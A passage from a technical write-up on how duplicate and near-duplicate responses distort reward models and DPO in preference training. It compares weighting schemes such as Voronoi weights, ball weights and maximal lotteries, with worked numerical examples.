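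The same argument shows that $x$ and $x'$ get rewards within $K\varepsilon/(4\lambda)$ of each other. The standard fit also has this property for any given set of responses, with a larger constant. The standard fit fails the definition only because adding $x'$ changes the rewards of the other responses, which the weights are designed to prevent.

All this applies to near-duplicates that are close enough, but variants a moderate distance apart can still change which response ranks first. Suppose c is at (1, 1) in the unit square and a and b are at two of the other corners. Response c has 37.5% of the space, which is below the roughly 42% at which b overtakes a. If we add two responses that annotators value exactly as much as c, at (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9), the three together have 43.5% of the space and b ranks first. Sharing weight stops near-duplicates from multiplying their influence without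 limit, but variants placed around the edge of a cell can still enlarge it.

### Estimating the weights

Nobody needs to compute the cells exactly. The definition of the weights as probabilities suggests estimating them by random sampling, and Procaccia and colleagues do this:

1. Embed every response. They used an OpenAI embedding model and then principal component analysis, which re-expresses each vector in terms of the directions in which the data vary most. They kept 1,500 of these directions.
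2. Choose the space $S$.
3. Draw random points from it. They drew 100,000.
4. Assign each point to the nearest response, and divide each response's count by the number of points.
5. Multiply the loss for each comparison by the two responses' weights, and train the reward model as usual.

For 2,000 responses, the fourth step takes 200 million distance calculations, which a graphics card can do in seconds. Developers have to repeat the step whenever they add responses, but they don't have to collect new judgements.

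The estimates for single responses are noisy. With 100,000 points and 2,000 responses, the average response receives 50 points, with a standard error of about 7. A response whose true weight is 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of receiving no points. Its estimated weight is then zero, and its comparisons drop out of the training data. This can easily happen because Voronoi weights can be arbitrarily small, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out.

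The estimated total share for a group of near-duplicates is much more accurate. If a group has 20% of the space, the standard error of its estimated share is about 0.13 percentage points. Any other response has almost the same win rate against each near-duplicate in the group, so the group's total share matters much more than how it is divided among them. A developer can check the remaining error by repeating the procedure with new random points and comparing the rewards.

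Unequal weights also reduce the effective amount of data. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean and developers pair responses at random, 1,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 250 equally weighted ones. If most of those comparisons involved near-duplicates, some of the loss only reflects repetition already in the data, and the rest is extra noise.

### When some pairs have more comparisons

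The weighted loss counts each pair once, as the loss for merged groups does, so the developer again has to divide by the number of comparisons. Each comparison between $x$ and $y$ gets the weight

$$\frac{w(x)\,w(y)}{n(x,y)},$$

where $n(x,y)$ is the number of times annotators compared the two.

Without the division, uneven counts can change the ranking even if there are no duplicates. In the example with a, b and c, suppose annotators compare a with c four times as often as the other pairs. If each comparison counts equally, c comes first and a last, because a loses to c 55% of the time and that pair now has the most weight.

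When every response appears in only one comparison, $n(x,y)$ is always 1 and dividing by it has no effect. If the developer paired the responses at random, the product of weights is still correct on average, because every pair had the same chance of selection. But if the developer chose pairs that looked informative, or always paired an expert's answer with a model's, some kinds of comparison are more common than they would be under random pairing, and the weights don't correct for this.

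A rough correction is to sort the responses into groups and rescale the weights of the comparisons between each pair of groups $G$ and $H$ so that they add up to $W(G)\,W(H)$, where $W$ is a group's total weight. Survey researchers adjust samples in a similar way when some kinds of people answered more often than others. As with merging, the result depends partly on how the developer draws the groups.

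### The choice of space

Halpern and colleagues describe the theorem as a guarantee relative to a fixed embedding, distance and space. The developer no longer has to find duplicates, but must decide which responses are possible and when two of them are close. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that the choice of space is arbitrary and strongly affects the weights.

The ranking can depend on where the developer sets the boundaries of the response space. Suppose responses a, b and c lie on a line at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the space runs from 0 to 1. Their weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and a ranks first. If the developer extends the space to 1.2, c's weight rises to 0.46 and b ranks first, even though the data are the same and the added stretch contains no observed response.

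An isolated response can gain even more. If ten responses lie between 0 and 0.1 and an eleventh lies at 0.9, the eleventh represents half of the space from 0 to 1. If it were garbled, results against it would still make up half of every other response's weighted average win rate. Developers should therefore check the responses with the largest weights before fitting the rewards, and remove any that are distant only because of an error. Someone trying to manipulate the ranking could also add one strange response instead of many similar ones.

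Procaccia and colleagues used the unit cube as the response space in their main experiment. Because the cube may contain many points that do not correspond to reasonable answers, they also tried a narrower space, in which each coordinate had to be within a factor of two of a coordinate seen in the data. They report that the weighted fit was robust to added near-duplicates in both spaces.

Each choice departs, or may depart, from the theorem's assumptions. Principal component analysis centres the data at zero, so nearly every response has some negative coordinates. If the cube's coordinates run from 0 to 1, as in the unit-square example, almost all the responses lie outside it. The narrower space depends on the observed responses, so adding a response can change it, but the theorem assumes a fixed space. A developer can avoid both problems by centring the space on the original data and leaving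 it unchanged when new responses arrive.

### Volume in 1,500 dimensions

Random points in a box with many dimensions are rarely close to any real response. Making every side of a 1,500-dimensional box 1% longer multiplies its volume by about 3 million, so almost all of the larger box lies in the thin added layer. In a 1,500-dimensional cube with coordinates from 0 to 1, a typical point is about 22 units from the origin, while many embedding models produce vectors of length 1. The weights therefore depend on which response is nearest to points where no sensible answer would be.

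The weights can still be informative. If the embeddings have length 1, the response nearest to a point is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with that point. When the space is a cube or ball centred on the origin, the responses' inner products with a random point are almost normally distributed, and their correlations are the responses' cosine similarities. Two very similar responses have almost the same inner product with any random point, so they share the points that would be nearest to either one if the other were absent.

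How fully near-duplicate responses share weight depends on how similar they are. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, with 30 responses of one kind and 10 of the other, and a similarity of 0.7 between kinds. The more common kind makes up 75% of the unweighted data. If responses of the same kind have a similarity of 0.99, it gets about 53% of the weight, close to an even split. If their similarity is 0.9, it gets about 59%. Looser paraphrases therefore keep some of the advantage of being more numerous, but the weighting removes well over half of it.

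A developer could replace the random points with a fixed collection of real answers, written by many people and models, and weight each observed response by how many of these answers are closer to it than to any other observed response. The weights would then reflect where answers actually occur. Repetition in the collection would affect them, but adding near-duplicates to the preference data would not change the collection. The bound on the change in reward still applies if $u$ is the share of reference answers that pass to the pair, which a developer can count directly. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) avoids the problem differently, by computing weights only from the distances between responses.

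### Missing comparisons

The second step of the proof also requires that annotators compared every pair of responses, because the halves of a split weight add up to the original only if both copies were compared with the same responses. Suppose the exact copy of c was compared with b but not with a. The comparison between b and c then keeps its full weight, while the comparison between a and c loses half. Response a's lead over b grows from 0.12 to about 0.23, even though the copy is exact and the weights are correct. Pooling the comparisons of c and its copy before fitting would prevent this. For near-duplicates, the rescaling by groups does something similar if each group has been compared with every other.

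Datasets with one pair per prompt pose a different problem. If a developer computes weights separately for each prompt, the two responses divide the response space between them. If they divide it equally for every prompt, every comparison has a weight of 1/4, so the method reduces to the standard fit and does not correct for crowded regions that extend over many prompts.

Computing one set of weights over all prompts could reduce the influence of common forms of response, such as refusals and numbered lists, but only if the embedding places responses of the same form close together. Ordinary text embeddings mostly capture topic, so they may place two refusals to unrelated questions far apart. Each refusal would then keep its full weight, while ten different answers about Paris would have their weights reduced. To down-weight refusals or numbered lists, a developer would need features that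 represent a response's form separately from its subject.

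## Choosing among weighting schemes

Voronoi weights are one of many ways to make similar responses share influence. Procaccia and colleagues call their scheme simple and leave open which alternatives work best in practice. Research on benchmarks gives a more systematic account of what weights should guarantee. A benchmark such as GLUE averages a language model's scores on several tasks. If its designers add many tasks that test nearly the same skill, the average favours models that are good at that skill. Berriaud and Wattenhofer study how to weight the tasks to prevent this. Their theory uses only the distances between points, so it also applies to responses.

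### Properties that weights should have

A weighting function takes any finite set of points and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If all the points are equally far apart, nothing distinguishes them and they should have equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer look for properties of equal weighting that can survive when the distances vary, and settle on five:

- Positivity: every point has a weight above zero. Adding a response can reduce the weight of another but never remove it from the data.
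- Symmetry: points that the distances cannot tell apart have equal weights. Three responses at the corners of an equilateral triangle get 1/3 each. If only two of the three sides are equal, the two responses at the ends of the third side still have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: two points that are very close together have almost equal weights.
- Continuity: moving every point slightly changes each weight only slightly. If a developer recomputes the embeddings with a slightly different model, no weight should jump.
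- Locality: adding a near-duplicate barely changes the weight of any point farther away than a chosen distance $\alpha$. A second refusal may take weight from the first and from similar answers, but it should take almost none from a distant recipe.

Clone fairness must hold with the same distance threshold for every set of points. If the threshold could depend on the set, the property would be trivial, because one could always choose a threshold smaller than the distance between the two closest points, so that no two points counted as close. The fixed threshold makes clone fairness stricter in one respect than robustness to approximate clones, which lets the threshold depend on the set of responses.

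### Fair shares or a fixed total

Locality allows a near-duplicate to change the weights of points within $\alpha$ by any amount. A stronger requirement, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer call "class continuity", is that when a tight group replaces a single point, the group's total weight stays close to the point's original weight. They reject it because, together with symmetry, it forces some very close points to have very different weights.

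Their example starts with two points, $o$ and $u$, at distance 1:

1. By symmetry, $o$ and $u$ each have a weight of 1/2.
2. Replace $u$ with two points that are a tiny distance apart and equally far from $o$. If their total stays at 1/2, symmetry gives them 1/4 each.
3. Replace one of those two with a pair of points that are far closer still. The new pair has a total of 1/4, so each of its members gets 1/8. The point that was not replaced keeps 1/4.

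(The weights approach these fractions as the distances shrink.) Three points now lie arbitrarily close together near the original position of $u$, but one has twice the weight of each of the others, which violates clone fairness.

If the same three points instead sit at the corners of a tiny equilateral triangle, all equally far from $o$, each gets weight 1/6 by symmetry. A small movement turns the earlier arrangement into this triangle but changes the weights from 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to 1/6 each, so continuity fails too.

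One of the requirements must be dropped, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the fixed total. For a benchmark, equal treatment of similar tasks may well matter more than a fixed total. Reward learning depends much more on the total, because the proof that weighted maximum likelihood is robust requires a response and its near-duplicate together to weigh almost the same as the response did alone.

### Weights from overlapping balls

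To construct weights with all five properties, Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat the points of the surrounding space as voters:

1. Choose a radius $r$ and draw a ball of that radius around each response.
2. Give one vote to every point that lies in at least one ball, and divide the vote equally among all the responses within distance $r$ of that point.
3. Add up the votes for each response, measured by volume, and divide by the total volume that the balls cover.

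In symbols, the weight of response $x$ is

$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \int_{B_r(x)} \frac{1}{n_r(z)}\,dz,$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball around $x$, $B$ is the region that all the balls cover together, and $n_r(z)$ is the number of responses within distance $r$ of the point $z$. The balls around two near-duplicates almost coincide, so the two responses share nearly all their votes. Balls whose centres are more than $2r$ apart do not overlap, which is why locality holds with $\alpha = 2r$.

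The unit square example from the discussion of Voronoi weights shows the difference. It has responses at three corners and a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1).

| Response | Voronoi weight | Ball weight, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.340 | 0.317 |
| (1, 0) | 0.240 | 0.317 |
| (1, 1) | 0.025 | 0.183 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.395 | 0.183 |

The near-duplicates have equal ball weights that total 0.367, slightly more than the 1/3 that (1, 1) had before the other one was added. With ball weights, the developer also doesn't have to decide where the response space ends. In the earlier example with responses at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a line, extending the space from 1 to 1.2 changed which response ranked first. With a ball radius below 0.15, each response has a weight of 1/3, however far the space extends.

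A single radius fixes how close two responses must be to share weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore also allow an average over many radii up to some maximum, in any proportions the developer chooses. The average keeps all five properties, with $\alpha$ equal to twice the maximum radius.

They prove these results for ordinary Euclidean distance. Under city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate, the overlap between two balls depends on the direction from one centre to the other, so the construction can violate symmetry. Cosine similarity avoids this problem if all embeddings have length 1, because two embeddings with similarity $c$ are then a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart.

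### Computing the ball weights

Calculating the weights exactly requires measuring every region in which a different set of balls overlaps, and $m$ responses can produce up to $2^m$ regions, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling. For each response, their basic algorithm draws $k$ random points from its ball, counts how many responses lie within $r$ of each point, and averages the reciprocals of the counts. It then divides each average by the sum of all the averages to get the weights.

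The number of points their formula requires to guarantee a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. For 2,000 responses, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence would take more than 200 billion points per response. Even an error of 0.01 is 20 times the average weight of 0.0005.

The guarantee is far stricter than most users need because it covers the worst case for every response at once. With 1,000 points per response, the standard error of each average is at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This takes 2 million points in total and 4 billion distance calculations, about 20 times as many as the Voronoi estimate with 100,000 points. Averaging over several radii multiplies the work, although Berriaud and Wattenhofer show how to reuse points from large balls for smaller ones.

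High dimensions make the radius harder to choose. Two balls overlap much less in many dimensions than in a plane, because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The next table gives the share of one ball that lies inside the other for two embeddings of length 1 in a 1,500-dimensional space.

| Cosine similarity | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 49% | 78% |
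| 0.90 | under 0.1% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.70 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 13% |

For vectors of length 1, a radius of 1 leaves even very close paraphrases with almost separate weights. With a radius of 4, responses at a similarity of 0.99 share about half their votes, while those at 0.90 share hardly any. The radius is therefore a soft version of the cut-off that merging requires, and a developer has to calibrate it on pairs that people have judged.

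At a radius of 4, the locality guarantee also no longer applies to any pair of responses, because it covers only those more than 8 apart and unit vectors are at most 2 apart. The small overlaps in the table still limit how much dissimilar responses affect one another, but that limit comes from the geometry of high dimensions rather than from the theorem.

### Do unequal weights harm the reward?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer test Voronoi weights against their list of properties and find that positivity holds and locality seems to hold. Symmetry can fail because the weights depend on the shape of the response space as well as on the distances between responses. Clone fairness fails in an example in the unit square, where one of two near-duplicates has almost 16 times the weight of the other.

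Continuity fails when a near-duplicate becomes an exact copy. As the response at (0.9, 1) moves towards (1, 1), its weight approaches 0.375 and the weight of (1, 1) approaches zero. When the two coincide, each has half of 0.375. Weights can also change sharply without exact copies. Suppose three responses lie side by side, very close together, at the middle of the square's bottom edge. The outer two each have nearly half the weight. Adding a fourth response just above the middle one, at the same tiny distance, reduces the outer two to about 1/8 each and gives the new response about 3/4.

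In both examples, weight moves only between responses that are close together. If those responses have the same win rates, how the weight is divided among them has no effect on the fitted rewards, as Procaccia and colleagues show in the second step of their proof. For near-duplicates at distance $\varepsilon$ with a total weight of $W$, redividing the weight changes any other response's weighted average win rate by at most $WK\varepsilon/4$. With $W = 0.42$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from the square, and $K = 2$, this limit is 2.1 percentage points. At a distance of 0.01, it is 0.2 points.

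That calculation assumes a representative dataset, and the division of weight matters more when labels are scarce. Suppose annotators compare each of two near-duplicates 50 times with a third response, and the true win rates are near one half. If the near-duplicates have equal weights, the standard error of their combined win rate is 5 percentage points. If the weights are in the ratio 0.025 to 0.395, it rises to 6.7 points, because half of the comparisons get almost no weight.

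The loss is much larger if the heavier response has few labels. With 5 comparisons for the heavier response and 95 for the lighter one, the standard error is 21 points under Voronoi weights. Equal weights reduce it to 11 points, which is still high. Weights proportional to the number of comparisons reduce it to 5 points, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons. Clone fairness thus helps with noise, but it is not quite the right requirement for reward learning.

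A developer could therefore calculate Voronoi weights, add them up within each tight group, and divide each total among the group's members according to how many comparisons each has. This needs a rule for where a group ends, but a mistake at the boundary has little effect because it moves weight between responses that are close together without changing their combined total. When the number of comparisons varies from one opponent to another, pooling the group's results against each opponent achieves the same thing more precisely. This reasoning is based on arithmetic and does not replace an experiment.

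Unequal weights also make manipulation possible. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that someone could add a near-duplicate that takes nearly all the weight of the original. In preference data this would be harmless if honest annotators judged both responses. But if the manipulator can also supply false labels for the new response, those labels replace the honest ones almost completely. In the unit square, the response at (0.9, 1) has 94% of the pair's weight, whereas it would have 50% under ball weights.

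Ball weights have a different weakness because they give up the fixed total. If the responses a, b and c from the three-response example lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the radius is 2, c has 36% of the weight and a ranks first. Adding an exact copy of c raises the combined weight of c and its copy to 44%, because they receive two shares of each vote in the regions where c's ball overlaps the others, while c alone received one. This exceeds the threshold of about 42%, so b overtakes a. Weighted maximum likelihood with these weights therefore fails even exact independence of clones, although the weights satisfy all five properties.

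If the radius were below 0.5, the balls around a, b and c would not overlap, and the copy would change nothing. Ball weights protect the reward as long as the radius is much larger than the distances within each group of near-duplicates and balls from different groups overlap little. The 1,500-dimensional table suggests that both conditions can be met when near-duplicates have a similarity of about 0.99 and different answers about 0.70. Real responses fill the range between those figures, where the developer has to accept some leakage of weight or leave some paraphrases uncorrected.

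Clustering avoids this leakage by giving each cluster the same total weight and dividing it equally among the members. Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention this option but object that weights from hard clusters do not vary smoothly, a problem merging also has at its cut-off. As a partial remedy, they suggest hierarchical clustering, which groups responses at several scales.

### Which opponents should count

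All these schemes rank responses by average win rate, and the weights determine the mix of opponents in that average. In the three-response example, a scheme ranks b above a if it gives c and its copies more than about 42% of the weight, and a above b if it gives them less. Choosing weights is therefore partly a choice about what the reward should measure, and at least three answers are defensible.

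Procaccia and colleagues target equal volume, using a weighted loss that counts every region of the response space in proportion to its size. This target is attractive because it does not depend on any particular language model. A developer can fix the space before collecting data, and the target stays the same when a new model generates a different mix of candidates.

The trouble is that volume depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose three responses have 10, 100 and 1,000 words, and length is the only feature. If the space runs from 0 to 1,000 words, their Voronoi weights are 5.5%, 49.5% and 45%. If the feature is instead the base-10 logarithm of length, running from 0 to 3, the weights are 50%, 33% and 17%. Both scales are reasonable, but neither is based on what annotators want. An embedding involves thousands of such scaling choices, none of them made for reward learning.

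The second possible target is how often the model produces each kind of answer, and it provides the strongest argument against correcting for clones at all. If candidates come from the reference policy, a response's average win rate is the chance that an annotator prefers it to what the model would otherwise have written, which a developer has good reason to care about. Suppose the model gives answers of kind c half the time and of kinds a and b a quarter of the time each. Response a beats a random answer from the model 51% of the time, and b does so 53% of the time. Someone who wants to improve on the model's present answers should choose b. A correction that gave each kind of answer a third of the weight would rank a first, and would discard true information about how often the model gives each kind.

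Halpern and colleagues reply that the number of variants of an answer often reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. Filtering can badly distort frequencies. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, 50 times with the single word "Yes" and 50 times with a differently worded explanation of why the answer is no. Deleting identical texts, a routine step, leaves one "yes" response and 50 "no" responses. These proportions don't describe the model, which was evenly split, or the people who use it. Halpern and colleagues also expect the problem to grow as models get better at paraphrasing fluently.

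The reply is convincing when developers have merged the data from several sources, drawn it from a changing pool of models, or filtered it for variety. It is much weaker when a developer samples independently from the model they are about to train, at the settings they will use in deployment, and keeps every sample. Even then, the target describes only the starting model. Once training has made c rare, the win rate against a mix that is half c no longer measures how a response compares with what the model now writes.

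Frequency may be evidence of quality, since an answer that many independent sources give is more likely to be right. But leaving duplicates in pairwise data does not use this evidence, because extra copies of a response c mainly help the responses that beat c most often. If c is frequent because it is correct, the standard fit raises the scores of answers that annotators wrongly prefer to it. A developer who wants to treat agreement as evidence has to add it to the labels or the reward in some other way.

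The third target is how often people would give each answer. The reward would then measure how a response compares with what a person might have written, and the target would not change with the model or its sampling settings. It suits tasks in which the model stands in for a human writer. The developer still has to decide which people to ask, and popular misconceptions would get large weights as opponents. Collecting the answers is also difficult now that people use language models to write them, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues gave up their human baseline.

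A developer who chooses a frequency target can still protect against duplicates. The weights can be computed from a separate sample of real answers, from the model or from people, instead of random points, as suggested earlier. If 80% of the sample falls near one group, the group's total weight is 80%, whether it contains three responses or forty. If the model gives an answer 5% of the time, the share estimated from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A weighting is robust when new entries in the preference dataset cannot change the target, and this is possible with all three targets.

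Developers can test how much the choice of target matters for their own data by fitting the rewards once under each target and comparing the rankings. The rankings can differ only for responses whose win rates cross.

### The schemes side by side

The guarantees in the table assume that annotators have compared every pair of responses often enough to give accurate win rates, and that the fit counts each pair once before weighting. The compute figures are for 2,000 responses and exclude the embedding step.

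| Scheme | Guarantee | Required inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | None when annotators disagree | None | None |
| Pooling identical responses | Exact independence of clones | A test for identical responses | One pass through the data |
| Equal weight per cluster | Copies within a cluster add no weight; weights jump at the cut-off | Embeddings and a cut-off | About 2 million distances |
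| Voronoi weights | Robustness to approximate clones | Embeddings and a bounded response space | 200 million distances for 100,000 random points |
| Ball weights | Five properties of the weights; stable rewards only if different groups barely overlap | Embeddings and a radius | 4 billion distances for 1,000 random points per response |
| Ball weights averaged over radii | The same, with locality set by the largest radius | Embeddings and a distribution of radii | Up to 4 billion distances per radius |
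| Weights from a separate sample of answers | Near-duplicates share a group's weight; the target stays fixed | Embeddings and answers from a model or from people | 2 million distances for 1,000 answers, plus collecting them |

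## What duplicates do to the trained policy

Duplicates can affect the trained policy in two ways. Duplicates in the preference data change the rewards that the policy is trained on. Duplicates among the texts that the policy can write affect the probability of an answer, because that probability is the sum over all the texts that express the answer. Merging or weighting the preference data addresses only the first effect.

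### How probability adds up

Preference training looks for a policy with a high average reward and a small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the best one is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}.$$

To see why, rewrite the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the average reward minus the penalty equals

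$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Now take a group $G$ of exact clones that all have the reward $r_G$. Adding up their probabilities gives

$$\pi^*(G) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G)\,e^{\beta r_G}}{Z}.$$

This formula depends on the group's total probability under the reference policy, not on the number of texts in the group. Training leaves each text's share of the group's probability unchanged.

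Suppose the reference policy chooses among answers a, b and c, and c has two wordings. If a and b start with probability 1/3 each and the two wordings of c with 1/6 each, c has the same total probability after training as it would with one wording. But if each of the four texts starts with probability 1/4, c starts with 1/2, and the ratio of its probability to a's is twice as high, both before and after training.

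The first case is the usual one for a language model. Its reference policy is fixed before preference training begins, so adding a response to the preference data cannot raise that response's reference probability. Earlier fine-tuning can raise it. If developers first fine-tune the model on example answers that include many versions of c, the model learns to write c more often. A system that chooses among stored replies, with equal starting probabilities, also gives extra weight to any reply stored twice.

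Duplicates can also hurt an answer when developers set the temperature close to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the policy gives answer A a probability of 40%, all on one wording, and answer B 60%, split evenly over three wordings that begin with different tokens. Each wording of B has only 20%, so the model writes A, just as a plurality election can elect a less popular position when similar candidates split the vote. The effect is smaller if the wordings of B begin alike, because their probabilities add up until the texts diverge.

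Reward errors can favour large groups of near-duplicates. With a very weak KL penalty, the policy concentrates on the single text with the highest reward. If two equally good answers have 30 and 10 wordings, and the errors are independent, the top-scoring text comes from the larger group 75% of the time. In practice, a reward model tends to make similar errors on similar texts, which reduces this advantage.

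### A small change in reward, a large change in output

In the three-response example, copying c in the comparisons moved the fitted rewards of a, b and c from 0.12, 0 and −0.12 to about 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09. The next table shows how this changes the ideal policy if the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. The penalty strength is $1/\beta$, and the three percentages are for a, b and c.

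| Penalty strength | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37, 33, 29 | 34, 37, 29 |
| 0.1 | 72, 22, 6 | 25, 68, 7 |
| 0.02 | 99.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 99.3, 0 |

The odds of $a$ against $b$ are $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is the gap between their rewards and $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, reversing a gap of about 0.1 lowers the probability of $a$ by only 4 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.02, the same reversal turns a policy that almost always gives $a$ into one that almost always gives $b$, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. These penalty strengths have meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, so they don't indicate how large the effect would be in a real training run.

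If the copy of c also has its own reference probability, so that four texts start at 25% each, the middle row becomes 24% for a, 64% for b and 13% for the two versions of c together. Including the copy in the comparisons put b ahead of a. The additional reference probability roughly doubles the share of c and slightly reduces the shares of a and b.

Robust rewards limit how much a near-duplicate can change the policy. If adding a near-duplicate changes no reward by more than $\delta$, it multiplies the probability of any existing response by a factor between $e^{-2\beta\delta}$ and $e^{2\beta\delta}$, provided the reference policy stays the same. With $\beta = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a probability can rise by at most 22%. To keep every rise below 5% at the same $\beta$, $\delta$ can be at most about 0.0024. A developer who uses weighted maximum likelihood therefore needs a tighter tolerance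 on the rewards when the KL penalty is weak (large $\beta$).

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive it from the formula for the ideal policy. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$r(x) - r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

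because $Z$ cancels. Any policy thus has an induced reward, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, for which it would be the best policy. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward difference and adjusts the policy until its induced rewards fit the comparisons.

Since the loss is the same, the induced rewards depend on the comparison distribution in the same way. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO produces a policy whose ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ ranks responses in the same order as their average win rates. If the policy can represent any distribution, DPO in the three-response example produces exactly the policies in the table, including the reversal. Duplicates still affect the policy when there is no reward model, and developers have no explicit rewards to inspect for the effect.

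They also give an example in which a small change in the candidates reverses DPO's preference. Half the annotators assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common among the candidates. DPO prefers the second response when the third makes up 2% of the candidates and the first when it makes up 4%, with the switch at about 3.7%. But annotators are almost evenly split between the first two responses (49.8% to 50.2%), so their average win rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Even with a penalty of 0.1, the reversal would barely change how often the policy gave either one.

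A test on survey data is more worrying. Shirali and colleagues took a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated a reward for each of the five options in each political group. When every option was equally common as an opponent, "not too likely" had the highest average win rate. When the researchers shifted 20% of the comparison distribution from some options to others, a different option came first. Adding two copies of one option would shift the distribution by about 23%. The result shows that real opinions can produce such a reversal, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose both the question and the shift. The options are also survey answers rather than chatbot responses.

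Near-duplicates that annotators compare with each other have a narrower effect in DPO. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the terms for a shared opening cancel in the loss. If two responses differ only in their last sentence, the comparison trains the model only on that sentence.

Developers can apply the corrections for duplicates to DPO by multiplying each comparison's loss by the same weight as before. The robustness proof doesn't cover standard DPO, which lacks the penalty on squared rewards that the proof relies on. Procaccia and colleagues tested their weights only on reward models.

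Another approach is to aim for a policy that maximises the average of the annotators' own rewards, which does not depend on the candidates at all. In the three-response example, the average reward of a is 0.23 above that of b, which is 0.23 above that of c. With a penalty of 0.1, the best policy for these averages gives a 90%, b 9% and c 1%, however many copies of c are in the data. Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the averages, so Shirali and colleagues pair each comparison with another by the same annotator. They use the pairs to estimate how much the reward difference varies between people, written $V$, and then replace DPO's predicted win rate $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$ with

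$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference.

This approximation is good when people disagree mildly, but in the three-response example it makes the prediction worse. Annotators prefer a to b 64% of the time. The uncorrected formula, with the true average rewards, predicts 56%, and the corrected one predicts 42%. Duplicates also do the most damage when people disagree strongly, so the correction is least reliable where a developer would want it most. Shirali and colleagues also give a loss that finds the right policy exactly, but it requires a label from every type of annotator on every pair and uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

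### Maximal lotteries

Some methods avoid the dependence on the comparison distribution by using the pairwise win rates without reducing them to one number per response. They build on the maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory that Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn later developed.

Write $M(x, y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$ for the margin by which annotators prefer $x$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is a probability distribution over responses. It is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

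$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0.$$

In other words, if one response comes from $p$ and another from $q$, annotators on average prefer the one from $p$ at least as often as the one from $q$. If some response wins a majority against every other, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response. Otherwise it usually spreads its probability over several responses.

In the three-response example, a beats b by a margin of 0.28, b beats c by 0.28, and c beats a by 0.10. It is enough to check the lottery against each single response:

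- Against a: $0.10\,p(c) - 0.28\,p(b) \ge 0$
- Against b: $0.28\,p(a) - 0.28\,p(c) \ge 0$
- Against c: $0.28\,p(b) - 0.10\,p(a) \ge 0$

Together these conditions force $p(a) = p(c)$ and $p(b) = (0.10/0.28)\,p(a)$. The lottery gives a and c about 42% each and b about 15%.

Adding an exact copy of c leaves a at 42% and b at 15%, and the two versions of c share the remaining 42% in any proportion. This is because the conditions against a and b depend on c and its copy only through their combined probability, and the condition against the copy is the same as the one against c. How often each response appeared in the comparisons has no effect, as long as the win rates are correct.

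Maximal lotteries also satisfy composition consistency, the two-stage choice between and within clone groups that Berker and colleagues suggest for RLHF. For lotteries, this means that a response $y$ in a group $G$ gets

$$p(y) = p(G)\;p_G(y),$$

where $p(G)$ is the probability the group would get as a single candidate, and $p_G$ is a maximal lottery among its members alone. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* credits this result to a 2016 paper by Brandl and others.

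Suppose all members of $G$ have the same margins against every outsider. Against an outsider, the lottery in the formula has the same expected margin as it would if $G$ were a single candidate, so that margin is not negative. Against a member of $G$, the outsiders' part of the lottery does as well as it would against $G$ as a single candidate, and $p_G$ does not lose on average to any member. Neither part contributes a negative amount, so the total expected margin is not negative.

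Suppose a revised version of c does no better than c against a and b, but 60% of annotators prefer it to c. The maximal lottery gives the revised version the whole 42%. This selects the preferred wording without raising the answer's total probability, whereas merging the two responses would discard the preference between them.

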